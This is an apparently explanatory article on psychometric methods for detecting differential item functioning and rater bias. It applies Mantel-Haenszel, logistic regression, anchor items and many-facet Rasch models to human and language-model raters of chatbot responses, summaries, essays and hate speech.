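The Mantel–Haenszel test sorts people into strata of similar ability and compares the groups within each stratum. Suppose 100 nurses and 100 programmers judge the drug comparison, and we divide them into strata by their scores on other comparisons. The nurses are the reference group and the programmers are the focal group, the one that might be at a disadvantage.

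| Stratum | Nurses right | Nurses wrong | Programmers right | Programmers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scores | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Higher scores | 45 | 5 | 38 | 12 |

In the lower stratum, the nurses' odds of being right are 30/20 = 1.5 and the programmers' are 20/30 = 0.67, a ratio of 2.25. In the higher stratum, the ratio is 2.84. The test combines the strata into a common odds ratio, dividing each product by the 100 people in the stratum:

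α = (30 × 30/100 + 45 × 12/100) / (20 × 20/100 + 5 × 38/100) = 14.4/5.9 = 2.44.

To check whether chance could explain this, we compare the 75 nurses who were right with the 25 + 41.5 = 66.5 we would expect if the groups did equally well within each stratum. *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective* (Ackerman and Ma, 2024) gives the formula for the test statistic, which is (8.5 − 0.5)²/9.88 = 6.5 here. This exceeds 3.84, the threshold for a 5% test, so the difference is statistically significant.

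The Educational Testing Service (ETS) puts the odds ratio on a scale called delta:

delta = −2.35 ln α = −2.35 × 0.892 = −2.10.

A negative value means the item favors the reference group. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) gives the ETS rule, which classifies DIF as large if the absolute value of delta is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. The value of 2.10 meets the first condition, but its standard error is about 0.78, so it is only 1.4 standard errors above 1, which is not significantly greater. The DIF therefore counts as intermediate. With twice as many raters and the same success rates, it would count as large.

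This calculation used 200 labels for one comparison, whereas MultiPref has four per comparison. Maeda and Lu say that such tests usually need hundreds or even thousands of people per group for each item. Developers could instead test a bundle of similar comparisons together, such as all those about drug interactions, for example with SIBTEST, a method that Shealy and Stout published in 1993.

Different raters judge different batches, so developers should match them on estimated ability instead of raw scores. Maeda and Lu did this with students who had taken adaptive tests with different questions, sorting the students into ten levels of estimated ability.

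Logistic regression can test for both kinds of DIF. If S is a rater's matching score and G is 1 for nurses and 0 for programmers, the model is

log-odds of a correct pick = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃SG.

When b₃ is 0, a nonzero b₂ indicates uniform DIF. A nonzero b₃ indicates non-uniform DIF. A likelihood-ratio test instead fits an item response model twice, once with the same difficulty and discrimination for both groups and once with separate values for the item being tested. If the separate values improve the fit by more than chance would explain, the item has DIF.

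Guessing complicates all these tests. With a guessing floor of 0.5, a rater's odds of being right are 1 + 2e^(θ − b). Making a comparison one point easier for nurses then multiplies their odds by 1.4 if θ is two points below b, and by 2.6 if it is two points above. An analyst who ignored the floor could mistake this constant shift in difficulty for non-uniform DIF. Wallin and Huang cite a 2024 study of international mathematics and science tests in which a poorly shaped response curve caused a related problem, and allowing a more flexible curve removed some of the apparent DIF.

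### DIF depends on which items are fair

To match nurses and programmers on ability, an analyst needs comparisons that measure both groups fairly. Suppose nurses had a log-odds advantage of 0.5 over equally able programmers on every comparison. Adding 0.5 to every nurse's ability and removing the advantage would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The analyst could then conclude that nurses are more able and that no comparison has DIF. The same ambiguity leaves abilities without a natural zero.

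Analysts usually resolve this ambiguity with anchor items, which they assume work the same way for both groups. DIF on any other item is then measured relative to the anchors. Wallin and Huang use a five-item example to show the effect of choosing bad anchors. Suppose nurses have no advantage over equally able programmers on comparisons 1 to 3, but an advantage of 0.6 on comparison 4 and 0.8 on comparison 5. Each row of the table fits the data equally well.

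| Assumption | Advantage on 1, 2 and 3 | Advantage on 4 | Advantage on 5 | Change in nurses' estimated mean ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons 1 to 3 are fair | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Comparison 5 is fair | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Advantages average zero | −0.28 | 0.32 | 0.52 | +0.28 |

An analyst who wrongly trusts comparison 5 would conclude that the three fair comparisons disadvantage nurses. But the nurses' advantage is 0.8 larger on comparison 5 than on comparison 1 in every row. The data can therefore show that two comparisons work differently relative to each other, but not which one is unfair.

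If nobody knows which items are fair, the analyst can start by treating all of them as anchors, drop those that appear to have DIF, and repeat until the set stops changing. This works only if the remaining items are fair, and Wallin and Huang stress that a stable set does not prove they are.

Another approach assumes that DIF is sparse, meaning that few items have it. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) explains that without anchors or an assumption like this, the problem has no definite answer. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) uses a related condition, choosing the scale that minimizes the total size of the DIF effects. In the example, this total is 1.4 if comparisons 1 to 3 are fair and 2.6 if comparison 5 is fair, so the method correctly treats comparisons 1 to 3 as fair.

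For the Rasch model, the method amounts to setting the median advantage to zero. It fails when most items have DIF in the same direction. If nurses' true advantages on five comparisons were 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, the median would be 0.6, so the two fair comparisons would appear to disadvantage nurses by 0.6 each.

Bayesian methods can avoid having to choose which items to treat as exactly fair by assuming that every item has some DIF, usually small and centered on zero. This may be more realistic, but it again assumes that the items don't mostly favor one group.

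Such choices can greatly change how many items show DIF. *Differential item functioning between English, German, and Spanish PROMIS® physical function ceiling items* reports 272 DIF analyses of the same 35 questions about people's physical abilities, such as lifting a heavy bag. The analyses found DIF in anywhere from none to all 35 of the questions. Most found it in only a few, and every analysis that found it in more than ten used likelihood-ratio criteria. A single analysis that finds DIF in some comparisons is therefore weak evidence unless other reasonable choices give the same result.

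Raters may also differ in ways nobody recorded, such as whether they look things up. Mixture models use the answers to infer groups of raters who differ in these ways. Wallin and Huang warn that these groups may be artificial. If the items work the same way for everyone, a mixture of several groups fits exactly as well as a single group with an unusual distribution of ability, so finding several groups is not evidence of DIF.

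### DIF as a missing ability

In the early 1990s, Ackerman, Shealy, Stout and others argued that DIF arises when an item draws on a second ability that the analyst has left out. Ackerman and Ma explain that DIF occurs only if the item draws on the second ability and the groups differ in that ability among people with the same first ability.

Suppose the chance of a correct pick on the drug comparison is σ(θ₁ + θ₂), where θ₁ is general skill at judging responses and θ₂ is medical knowledge. A nurse and a programmer both have θ₁ = 0, but the nurse has θ₂ = 1 and the programmer has θ₂ = 0. The nurse then has a 73% chance of picking correctly, and the programmer has a 50% chance. If we match them on θ₁ alone, the comparison appears to have DIF. But a programmer with θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1 would also have a 73% chance, so there is no DIF once we match on both abilities.

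This can happen even when both groups have the same average on the second ability. Suppose both groups average 0 in medical knowledge, but the nurses average −1 in general skill and the programmers average 1. Within each group, both abilities have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.4. A nurse with general skill θ₁ = 0 is one point above the nurses' average, so that nurse's expected medical knowledge is 0.4. A programmer with θ₁ = 0 is one point below the programmers' average, so the expected value is −0.4. Among raters with the same general skill, nurses therefore score 0.8 points higher in medical knowledge on average.

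Differences in correlation can produce non-uniform DIF. If all the averages are 0 but the correlation between general skill θ₁ and medical knowledge is 0.8 among nurses and 0.2 among programmers, nurses' expected lead in medical knowledge over programmers with the same θ₁ is 0.8θ₁ − 0.2θ₁ = 0.6θ₁. This lead is positive for nurses with above-average general skill and negative for those below average.

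Ackerman and Ma describe a simulation that Ackerman and Evans published in 1994. Its 30 items ranged from ones that relied almost entirely on the first ability to ones that relied almost entirely on the second. One group averaged two standard deviations higher than the other on the first ability and two lower on the second. Items 1 to 9 and 22 to 30 showed DIF every time when the researchers matched people on total score, but no item showed DIF when they matched people on both abilities.

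The simulation confirms that a missing ability is enough to produce DIF, but the DIF was easy to detect because the groups were much further apart than most real groups and the researchers knew everyone's true abilities. Analysts of real tests have to match test takers on estimated abilities. For tests designed to cover two domains, *Applying Logistic Regression to Detect Differential Item Functioning in Multidimensional Data* proposes matching on subtest scores that reflect which domains each item draws on.

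DIF can also occur without a missing ability. Ackerman and Ma report another simulation in which two groups had identical distributions of both abilities. On four of the 30 items, one group could make up for weakness in one ability with strength in the other, while the second group couldn't. Three of those items showed DIF in 65% to 85% of runs. In similar earlier work, the DIF remained after matching on both abilities. Raters might differ in this way if one group had learned to reject any response with an error and another had learned to weigh the error against the rest of the response.

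### Evidence from 42,180 school test items

Maeda and Lu's study suggests that missing abilities explain much of the DIF in real tests. They used 42,180 English and mathematics items written for American students in grades 3 to 11. For each of eight pairs of groups, such as girls and boys, they trained a language model to predict an item's DIF from its text. They then estimated how much each word contributed to the predictions.

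Many of the influential words were related to particular parts of the subject. "Summarize", "inference" and "evidence", for example, predicted DIF in favor of girls, while "rounded", "growth" and "nearest" predicted DIF in favor of boys. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may write better than boys with the same overall score. If so, the DIF reflects a minor sub-domain that the test was supposed to cover, and removing those items would make the test worse.

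The predictions explained 4% to 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on the pair of groups. Sampling error accounts for some of the weak results. For Native American and White students, the typical standard error of an item's DIF was 0.47, larger than the standard deviation of DIF across items (0.40), so there was little real variation to predict. But sampling error doesn't account for the weak result for English learners and other students. Their DIF varied most across items, and only about a sixth of that variation was sampling error, yet the predictions explained just 8% of it. The language model had no access to reading passages or images, which may have mattered more than the wording of the questions.

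The link to sub-domains also depends on how the words are interpreted. A direct test would estimate a separate writing ability for each student and check whether the DIF disappeared. Some words, such as "a" and "two", seemed meaningless, and names such as "John" and "Karen" tended to predict DIF in favor of White students, which is hard to attribute to a sub-domain. The item writers had also tried to remove biased content, so sub-domains may explain a larger share of the remaining DIF than they would in unscreened material.

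Maeda and Lu add that boys probably did better on the other items, but only the writing items stood out because there were fewer of them. The same could happen with preference data. If 90% of the comparisons are about code and 10% about medicine, matching on overall score mostly matches raters on coding ability, and the medical comparisons will show DIF in favor of nurses. If the proportions are reversed, the coding comparisons will show DIF in favor of programmers, even though the raters' knowledge is the same.

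DIF of this kind is useful to developers who want to know where raters are competent. If a group of comparisons shows DIF in the same direction, the model may need a separate ability for that domain. But the missing dimension could also be a taste, since a preference for cautious answers enters the formula in the same way as medical knowledge.

### When the rater's standard changes

The analyses so far treated raters as test takers. If we instead treat a rater as an instrument that measures responses, the corresponding problem is differential rater functioning (DRF), a change in how a rater judges depending on the group, topic or condition being judged. For example, a rater might be harsher on medical answers than on legal ones, or harsher on answers written in a particular dialect.

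In the many-facet Rasch model, each rater has a constant severity ρ. Differential rater functioning (DRF) adds a further amount φ only for responses with a particular feature. For example, a rater with ρ = 0.5 and φ = 0.8 for bullet points marks answers down by 0.5 if they have no bullet points and by 1.3 if they do.

The constant severity cancels in comparisons, but the extra severity may not. Suppose response A has a quality of 2 and response B a quality of 1. If both are plain, the rater picks A 73% of the time. If only A has bullet points, the extra severity shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.2, and the rater picks A 55% of the time. If both have bullet points, the extra severity cancels, and the rater again picks A 73% of the time. A rater who is harsher on all medical answers therefore shows no sign of it when comparing two answers to the same medical question.

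Bias-Aware Ranking from Pairwise comparisons (BARP), a model that Shejole and colleagues describe in their review of related work, includes the part that remains. In slightly different notation, its formula is

P(A over B) = σ((r_A − r_B) + t(g_A − g_B)).

Here g is 1 if a response belongs to a given group, such as those with bullet points, and 0 if it doesn't. The number t is the rater's bias toward that group, which is −0.8 for the rater in the example. The bias has no effect when both responses belong to the group or neither does, and a large enough difference in quality can outweigh it. With a quality gap of 3 in A's favor, the same rater would still pick a bulleted A over a plain B 90% of the time.

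BARP also has an anchor problem. Adding 1 to every rater's t and subtracting 1 from the reward of every bulleted response leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show that one rater favors bullet points more than another, but not whether raters overrate them on average or bulleted answers really are better. An analyst could assume either that the raters' biases average zero or that bulleted and plain answers are equally good on average. If bullet points do make answers clearer, the second assumption would treat a justified preference for them as bias.

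A bias that one profession shares will also appear as DIF between groups of raters. Suppose nurses have t = 1 toward cautious answers, programmers have t = 0, and the better response always leads by one point. When only the better response is cautious, nurses pick it 88% of the time and programmers 73%. When only the worse response is cautious, nurses pick the better one 50% of the time and programmers still 73%. Greater medical knowledge should help nurses in both cases. Developers can therefore look for a taste by checking whether the DIF changes direction when the cautious response is the wrong one. This requires an answer key from outside the group and enough comparisons in which the worse response is the cautious one.

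## What these tests have found about raters in different contexts

Researchers have run such tests on ratings of summaries, essays, hate speech and smells, but rarely on comparisons of chatbot responses. In most of the studies below, people or language models scored one thing at a time on a scale. Their judgments varied with the context, which could be the source of a text, the question asked about it, the group it concerned or how far into a session the rater was. It is harder to tell whether the variation came from the rater's competence, taste or state at the time.

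### Severity toward different summary sources

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, whose reanalysis of OpenAI's summary ratings changed the ranking of AI systems, also estimated how severe each rater was toward each source of summaries. The 15 raters had scored news summaries from 19 sources on a scale of 1 to 7 for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage of the article and overall quality. Three raters were lenient toward most sources and three others were severe, but individual raters' severity also varied from source to source. Their tendency to avoid both ends of the scale, known as centrality, varied by source too and was strongest in rater R10.

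Small samples could explain much of this variation. The 6,312 ratings average about 22 for each pairing of a rater with a source, and the model uses these to estimate a severity and six thresholds between scores. If a rater were equally severe toward every source but chance moved each score by about one point, an average of 22 scores would have a standard error of 0.21, and the highest and lowest of 19 such averages would typically differ by about 0.8 points. The scores were also bunched at the top of the scale. If a rater gives a source only 7s, the data place no lower limit on that rater's severity.

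Because the researchers had to fit a separate model to each source, they have no test of whether a rater's severity varied more than chance would predict. They could test this by shuffling the source labels among the summaries that a rater scored for the same article, refitting the models and measuring how much severity varies when the labels are random.

Fitting each source separately also makes the new ranking less reliable. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of an article, so a generally lenient rater should have raised every source's scores by about the same amount, and correcting for that leniency would hardly change the order. The changes probably depend more on severity toward particular sources. But a fit to one source has no natural zero, so it cannot separate the severity of the raters from the quality of the summaries. The system that ranked first after the adjustment had received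 scores from raters with high estimated severity, including R10.

If some of the variation is real, it could reflect competence or taste. For example, a rater who misses invented facts will seem lenient toward a source that invents them, and one who dislikes summaries that copy the article's first three sentences will seem severe toward the one source that did this. Tiredness is a less likely cause, since raters usually scored all the sources for an article together. Competence is easiest to test on the factual accuracy scale, because researchers can check summaries against the article or plant false statements in them.

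In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models grade 2,377 student essays, and each model graded every essay it received at least three times. On essays scored from 0 to 1,000, the most and least severe models differed by 219 points, although all 12 correlated about equally well with human scores (between 0.47 and 0.56). Sunkavalli ranked the models by their agreement with human scores and checked whether adjusting for severity reversed the order of any pair. The largest reversal was 0.029, which could be due to chance, since shuffled data produced reversals of up to about 0.107. Real differences in severity therefore don't guarantee that an adjusted ranking is better than the raw one.

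### Language models on a ten-question hate speech survey

Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer ten questions about social media comments, such as whether a comment was insulting, called for violence or was hate speech overall. They fixed the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question at values estimated from human raters, then measured how the models differed from those raters. All nine were less severe than the median human rater, meaning they called comments hateful more readily.

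The researchers then added a term for each pair of model and question, using 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings. Of these 90 terms, 30 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about nine at the loosest threshold the researchers marked, 10%. On the overall hate speech question, all nine models were less severe, meaning they applied the label more readily, than their answers to the other questions would predict. They were generally more severe than expected on dehumanization, violence and genocide.

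One comment told an immigrant, with profanity, to learn the language. About 65% of people rated it dehumanizing, but only two of the nine models did. Another comment described violence against disabled people. Both people and models rated it violent, but 75% of people and only one model rated it as a call to kill a large group. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models answer the most serious questions more literally, but apply the general label to almost any negative language near a mention of a targeted group.

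This looks more like a different interpretation of the questions than a lack of competence. On the question about mass killing, the literal reading may be the better one. When all nine models depart from the human scale in the same direction, the human ratings that define the scale may also be the cause. The same caution applies to a second test, on 5,990 comments. In that test, 82 of 126 terms for a comment's target group were significant, and all nine models saw hatefulness in comments about Muslims more readily than the human scale predicted. Either the models were especially sensitive to these comments, or the human raters were not sensitive enough.

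Reversing the order of the questions, so that the question about genocide came first, made most of the models more severe. The change was significant only for the four models with the lowest scores on an index of general capability. In the most affected model, the odds of choosing a higher rating over the next lower one fell by almost half. The comments were the same in both versions, so the change can't reflect what the model knows about their subject. It is closer to an effect of the rater's state, though more capable raters may be less susceptible to it.

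These results apply to the specific model versions tested. In Sunkavalli's study, all five changes of model version shifted severity, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Regrading the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts. Developers could check human raters similarly by mixing the same small set of comparisons into their work every few weeks, although people may remember their earlier answers, unlike language models called afresh each time.

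How hard a judgment is for a rater also depends on the criterion. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted separate many-facet Rasch models to the scores that a panel of eight people and a panel of 17 language models gave to 1,600 news summaries. They called a judgment hard for a panel if the panel's scores were unusually far from the fitted model's predictions. Judging a summary's consistency with the article was hard for the language models in 75% of cases and for the people in 51%, while judging coherence was hard for the language models in 35% of cases and for the people in 57%.

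The human and language-model panels agreed moderately about which summaries were good (a rank correlation of 0.37) but hardly at all about which judgments were hard (0.09). When the panels were limited to the three human experts and the larger language models, the correlation for summary quality rose to 0.69, but the one for hardness stayed at 0.09. A single score for agreement with people would therefore not show which judgments are hard for language models. However, this measure of hardness also has no answer key, so a judgment may look easy because the whole panel missed the same error.

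### Raters judging content about their own group

In the earlier *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) used human ratings from the same hate speech survey to ask whether people judge comments about their own racial group differently. They fitted the many-facet Rasch model separately to comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people, keeping the difficulty of the questions the same. They then subtracted each rater's severity on the first set from their severity on the second. A positive result, or lean, means that the rater is quicker to see hatefulness in comments targeting Black people than in comments targeting white people.

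The median lean was 0.35 among Black raters and −0.03 among white raters. A typical Black rater who is equally likely to choose either of two adjacent ratings for a comment about white people has a 59% chance of choosing the more hateful one for an equally hateful comment about Black people. For a typical white rater, the chance is 49%. The difference between the medians is very unlikely to be due to chance, but leans varied widely within both groups.

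Much of that spread is probably noise. The data contained 19,686 judgments of comments targeting Black people and 7,333 of comments targeting white people, and 4,276 raters had judged both kinds. On average, these raters judged at most 4.6 comments targeting Black people and 1.7 targeting white people, though they answered ten questions about each comment. When the researchers instead gave each rater a separate term for each targeted group, most of the terms were not significantly different from zero. The study therefore provides good evidence about the average difference between groups but little evidence about any one rater.

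Leans also differed by political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not significantly by income or education. The statistical evidence was strongest for political ideology, which suggests that values play a part. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues likewise linked ratings of toxic language to raters' beliefs as well as their identities.

But competence could also contribute, since members of a targeted group may recognize a coded insult that others miss. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity*, argue that raters who identify with the subject of a comment give more nuanced ratings than randomly chosen raters. More nuanced ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, though, and accuracy is hard to define here. For this reason, Sachdeva and colleagues call the differences "sensitivities" rather than "bias". For coded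 insults, researchers could at least check whether raters know what an expression means before asking how hateful it is.

*Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) compared groups of crowdworkers who had judged the same Wikipedia comments. About ten people judged each comment. Native English speakers called 20.0% of comments personal attacks, and non-native speakers 14.4%. In a separate dataset, women called 16.4% of comments toxic, and men 12.1%. Raters over 30 also applied such labels more often than younger raters.

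The gap between native and non-native speakers has at least two explanations. Suppose 15% of the comments are attacks, and non-native speakers flag 60% of the attacks and 6% of the other comments, which is about 14% of all comments.

| Explanation | Attacks that native speakers flag | Other comments that they flag | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| They understand more of the insults | 97% | 6% | 20% |
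| They are quicker to take offense | 70% | 11% | 20% |

Only the first explanation is clearly about competence. To tell the explanations apart, we need to know which comments are attacks. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues estimated how often each rater flagged real attacks and passed other comments, but they treated the majority's label as the truth, and that label is wrong when most raters miss an attack.

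They analyzed gender, age, education and language together. Age affected both measures in all three datasets, and language affected at least one measure in each dataset, but education had no significant effect on either measure. The education result doesn't show whether a medical degree helps someone judge medical answers, because the task required no specialist knowledge.

### Two standards among ten similar raters

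Grouping raters by demographics may miss important differences between them. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) had ten people with similar backgrounds each decide whether 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration were racist. All ten agreed that 5% of the comments were racist and that 24% were not, but they disagreed about the other 71%. One rater flagged 379 comments as racist, while another flagged 1,575.

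The researchers treated the comments as test takers and the raters as instruments, and estimated the number of dimensions from the data. They found two, with six raters using one and four using the other. Each dimension amounts to a separate ranking of the comments from least to most racist. Severity doesn't explain the split, because both groups included people who flagged readily and people who seldom did. Persistent carelessness doesn't either, because someone who clicked at random would have a loading near zero, and the lowest loading was 1.20. Every rater judged every comment, so small samples are a much weaker explanation here than in the summary data.

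The two dimensions correlated at 0.60. If scores on both are normally distributed, the groups would rank about 30% of random pairs of comments in opposite orders (arccos(0.60)/π). Unlike a constant difference in severity, this disagreement would therefore remain if raters compared comments instead of rating them.

The comments on which the groups disagreed contained more political language than the rest, and the researchers suggest that the groups disagreed about where opinion ends and racism begins. That suggests a difference in taste, or in what the groups think racism means. But the same pattern could come from a difference in knowledge, if some comments alluded to Italian politics in ways that only one group understood. The researchers don't report how much worse a model with a single dimension would fit, so it is unclear how strong the evidence for a second dimension is.

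### Time as a context

Raters may also judge differently as they work. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* describes a model that uses the order in which each person rated things. It allows for two effects:

- **Discrimination changes with position.** Scores may follow real differences more closely once raters have warmed up, and less closely when they tire. The model estimates one smooth curve for all raters.
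- **Severity depends on the previous item.** After something of quality θ, a rater's expected severity shifts by ρθ. If ρ = 0.3 and the previous item had a quality of 2, the rater becomes 0.6 more severe.

The researchers applied the model to 100 people who each rated ten smells on pleasantness, warmth, familiarity and edibility. Discrimination rose from 0.86 times its typical level at the first smell to about 1.10 times at the eighth or ninth, then fell to 1.05 at the tenth. This suggests raters were warming up, with at most slight fatigue, though ten smells is a short session. Some raters seemed to react strongly to the previous smell, but even their estimates were compatible with no effect.

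In this experiment, order mattered much less than the pairing of rater and smell. The researchers compared models by WAIC, an estimate of how badly a model would predict new data. Letting each rater's severity vary by smell, and adding a related term for smells and scales, lowered WAIC by about 1,500, while adding the effects of order lowered it by only another 14.

When raters compare two responses, the change in discrimination matters more than the change in severity. If discrimination multiplies the reward gap, a rise from 0.86 to 1.10 would increase accuracy from 70% to 75% on pairs with a gap of 1. A shift in severity caused by the previous prompt would apply to both responses and cancel out. The first response a rater reads could still affect how they judge the second, which is a reason to randomize the order.

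In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that raters who spend long periods with distressing material may come to favor responses that validate the user's feelings immediately and at length. This temporary change in taste would come from strain rather than practice, and it need not make raters less consistent. They offer a hypothesis and a way to test it, but no new data. Most of the evidence of strain they cite comes from people who moderate harmful content rather than compare chatbot responses.

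If strained raters produce a share f of the labels, and strain changes their chance of picking a response by δ, the chance across all labels changes by fδ. For example, if f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. That split implies a reward gap of 0.12, which collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove.

Shared conditions also make raters less independent. In another of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group. Together they provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. These values are illustrative, and no one has measured this correlation among people who provide preference data.

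### Telling fatigue from lack of skill

A tired expert and a rested novice can be equally accurate, but they should make different mistakes. The table lists patterns that developers could look for in raters' answers to gold items spread through a session.

| What to check | Lack of skill in medicine | Fatigue | Change in taste under strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| When errors occur | From the first item onward | Later in the session, with recovery after a break | After distressing prompts |
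| Where errors occur | In medicine | In every domain judged at that time | Mostly on emotional subjects |
| Obvious mistakes in a response | Rater usually catches them | Rater misses some of them | Rater catches them but may excuse them in a warm response |
| Repeated comparisons | May be consistent | More contradictions late in the session | Picks move in one direction |

No single row is conclusive. Fatigue might affect medical ratings first if checking a dose takes more concentration than judging a poem, and a novice who practices will improve during the session. The direction of the errors helps identify a taste, as with the nurses who favored cautious answers. Fatigue should push accuracy toward 50% whichever response is warmer, while a growing preference for warmth should lower it only when the warmer response is the wrong one.

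The order of work can make it impossible to separate the effect of subject from the effect of time of day. Suppose a rater is right 90% of the time in the morning and 70% in the afternoon on every subject. If law always comes in the morning and medicine in the afternoon, the rater will appear to know law better than medicine. Mixing the subjects at random separates the two effects. Even then, detecting a drop from 90% to 70% in one rater with the usual 80% power takes about 59 gold items from each half of the day. Developers can detect a common pattern with fewer items per rater by averaging over many raters, but the average won't show which raters are tired.

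Preference datasets seldom contain the information needed to study raters in different contexts. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, they usually include the prompt, the responses and the rater's choice, often a time stamp, and sometimes the rater's identity. They usually lack direct measures of the rater's state and records of time on task, breaks, workload, earlier exposure to disturbing material and how the company assigned the work. Analysts can estimate some of this. A long gap between time stamps suggests a break, and the share of sensitive prompts among a rater's recent comparisons gives a rough measure of exposure.

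If many raters change how they rate at the same time, new instructions are a more likely cause than fatigue or lack of skill. Without rater identities, analysts can look only for changes in the whole pool, and those changes could mean that different people were working.

### From an interaction to a lack of competence

An interaction between rater and context larger than chance would produce shows that one score per rater is inadequate, but not that the rater is less competent in one of the contexts. Suppose a rater agrees with the majority on 85% of legal comparisons and 50% of medical ones, over hundreds of each. The rater may be guessing about medicine. But if the majority's medical picks are no better than chance, any rater whose errors are independent of the majority's will agree with it half the time, even one who is always right.

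An external answer key would separate these cases. On medical gold items, a guesser would score about 50% and the expert close to 100%. The two responses in each item should differ only in the planted error, and the items should appear throughout the session. A low score that persists under these conditions is good evidence that the rater is bad at detecting that kind of error. The studies above had no such key and relied on human ratings, a majority vote or agreement among the raters themselves.

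Some of their findings would also disappear if raters compared responses instead of scoring them. A rater who avoids both ends of a scale can still pick the better response every time, and severity toward a particular group or source can change the pick only when the two responses differ in group or source.

The summarization project would be a good place to start because OpenAI collected comparisons between summaries as well as scores. If the same raters did both, researchers could test whether those who scored a source harshly also picked against it in comparisons. To study competence by subject, researchers would need new data in which several raters judge the same comparisons in at least two subjects, in random order and with gold items in each. Repeating some comparisons early and late in a session would also help show whether a rater's judgment changes over time.
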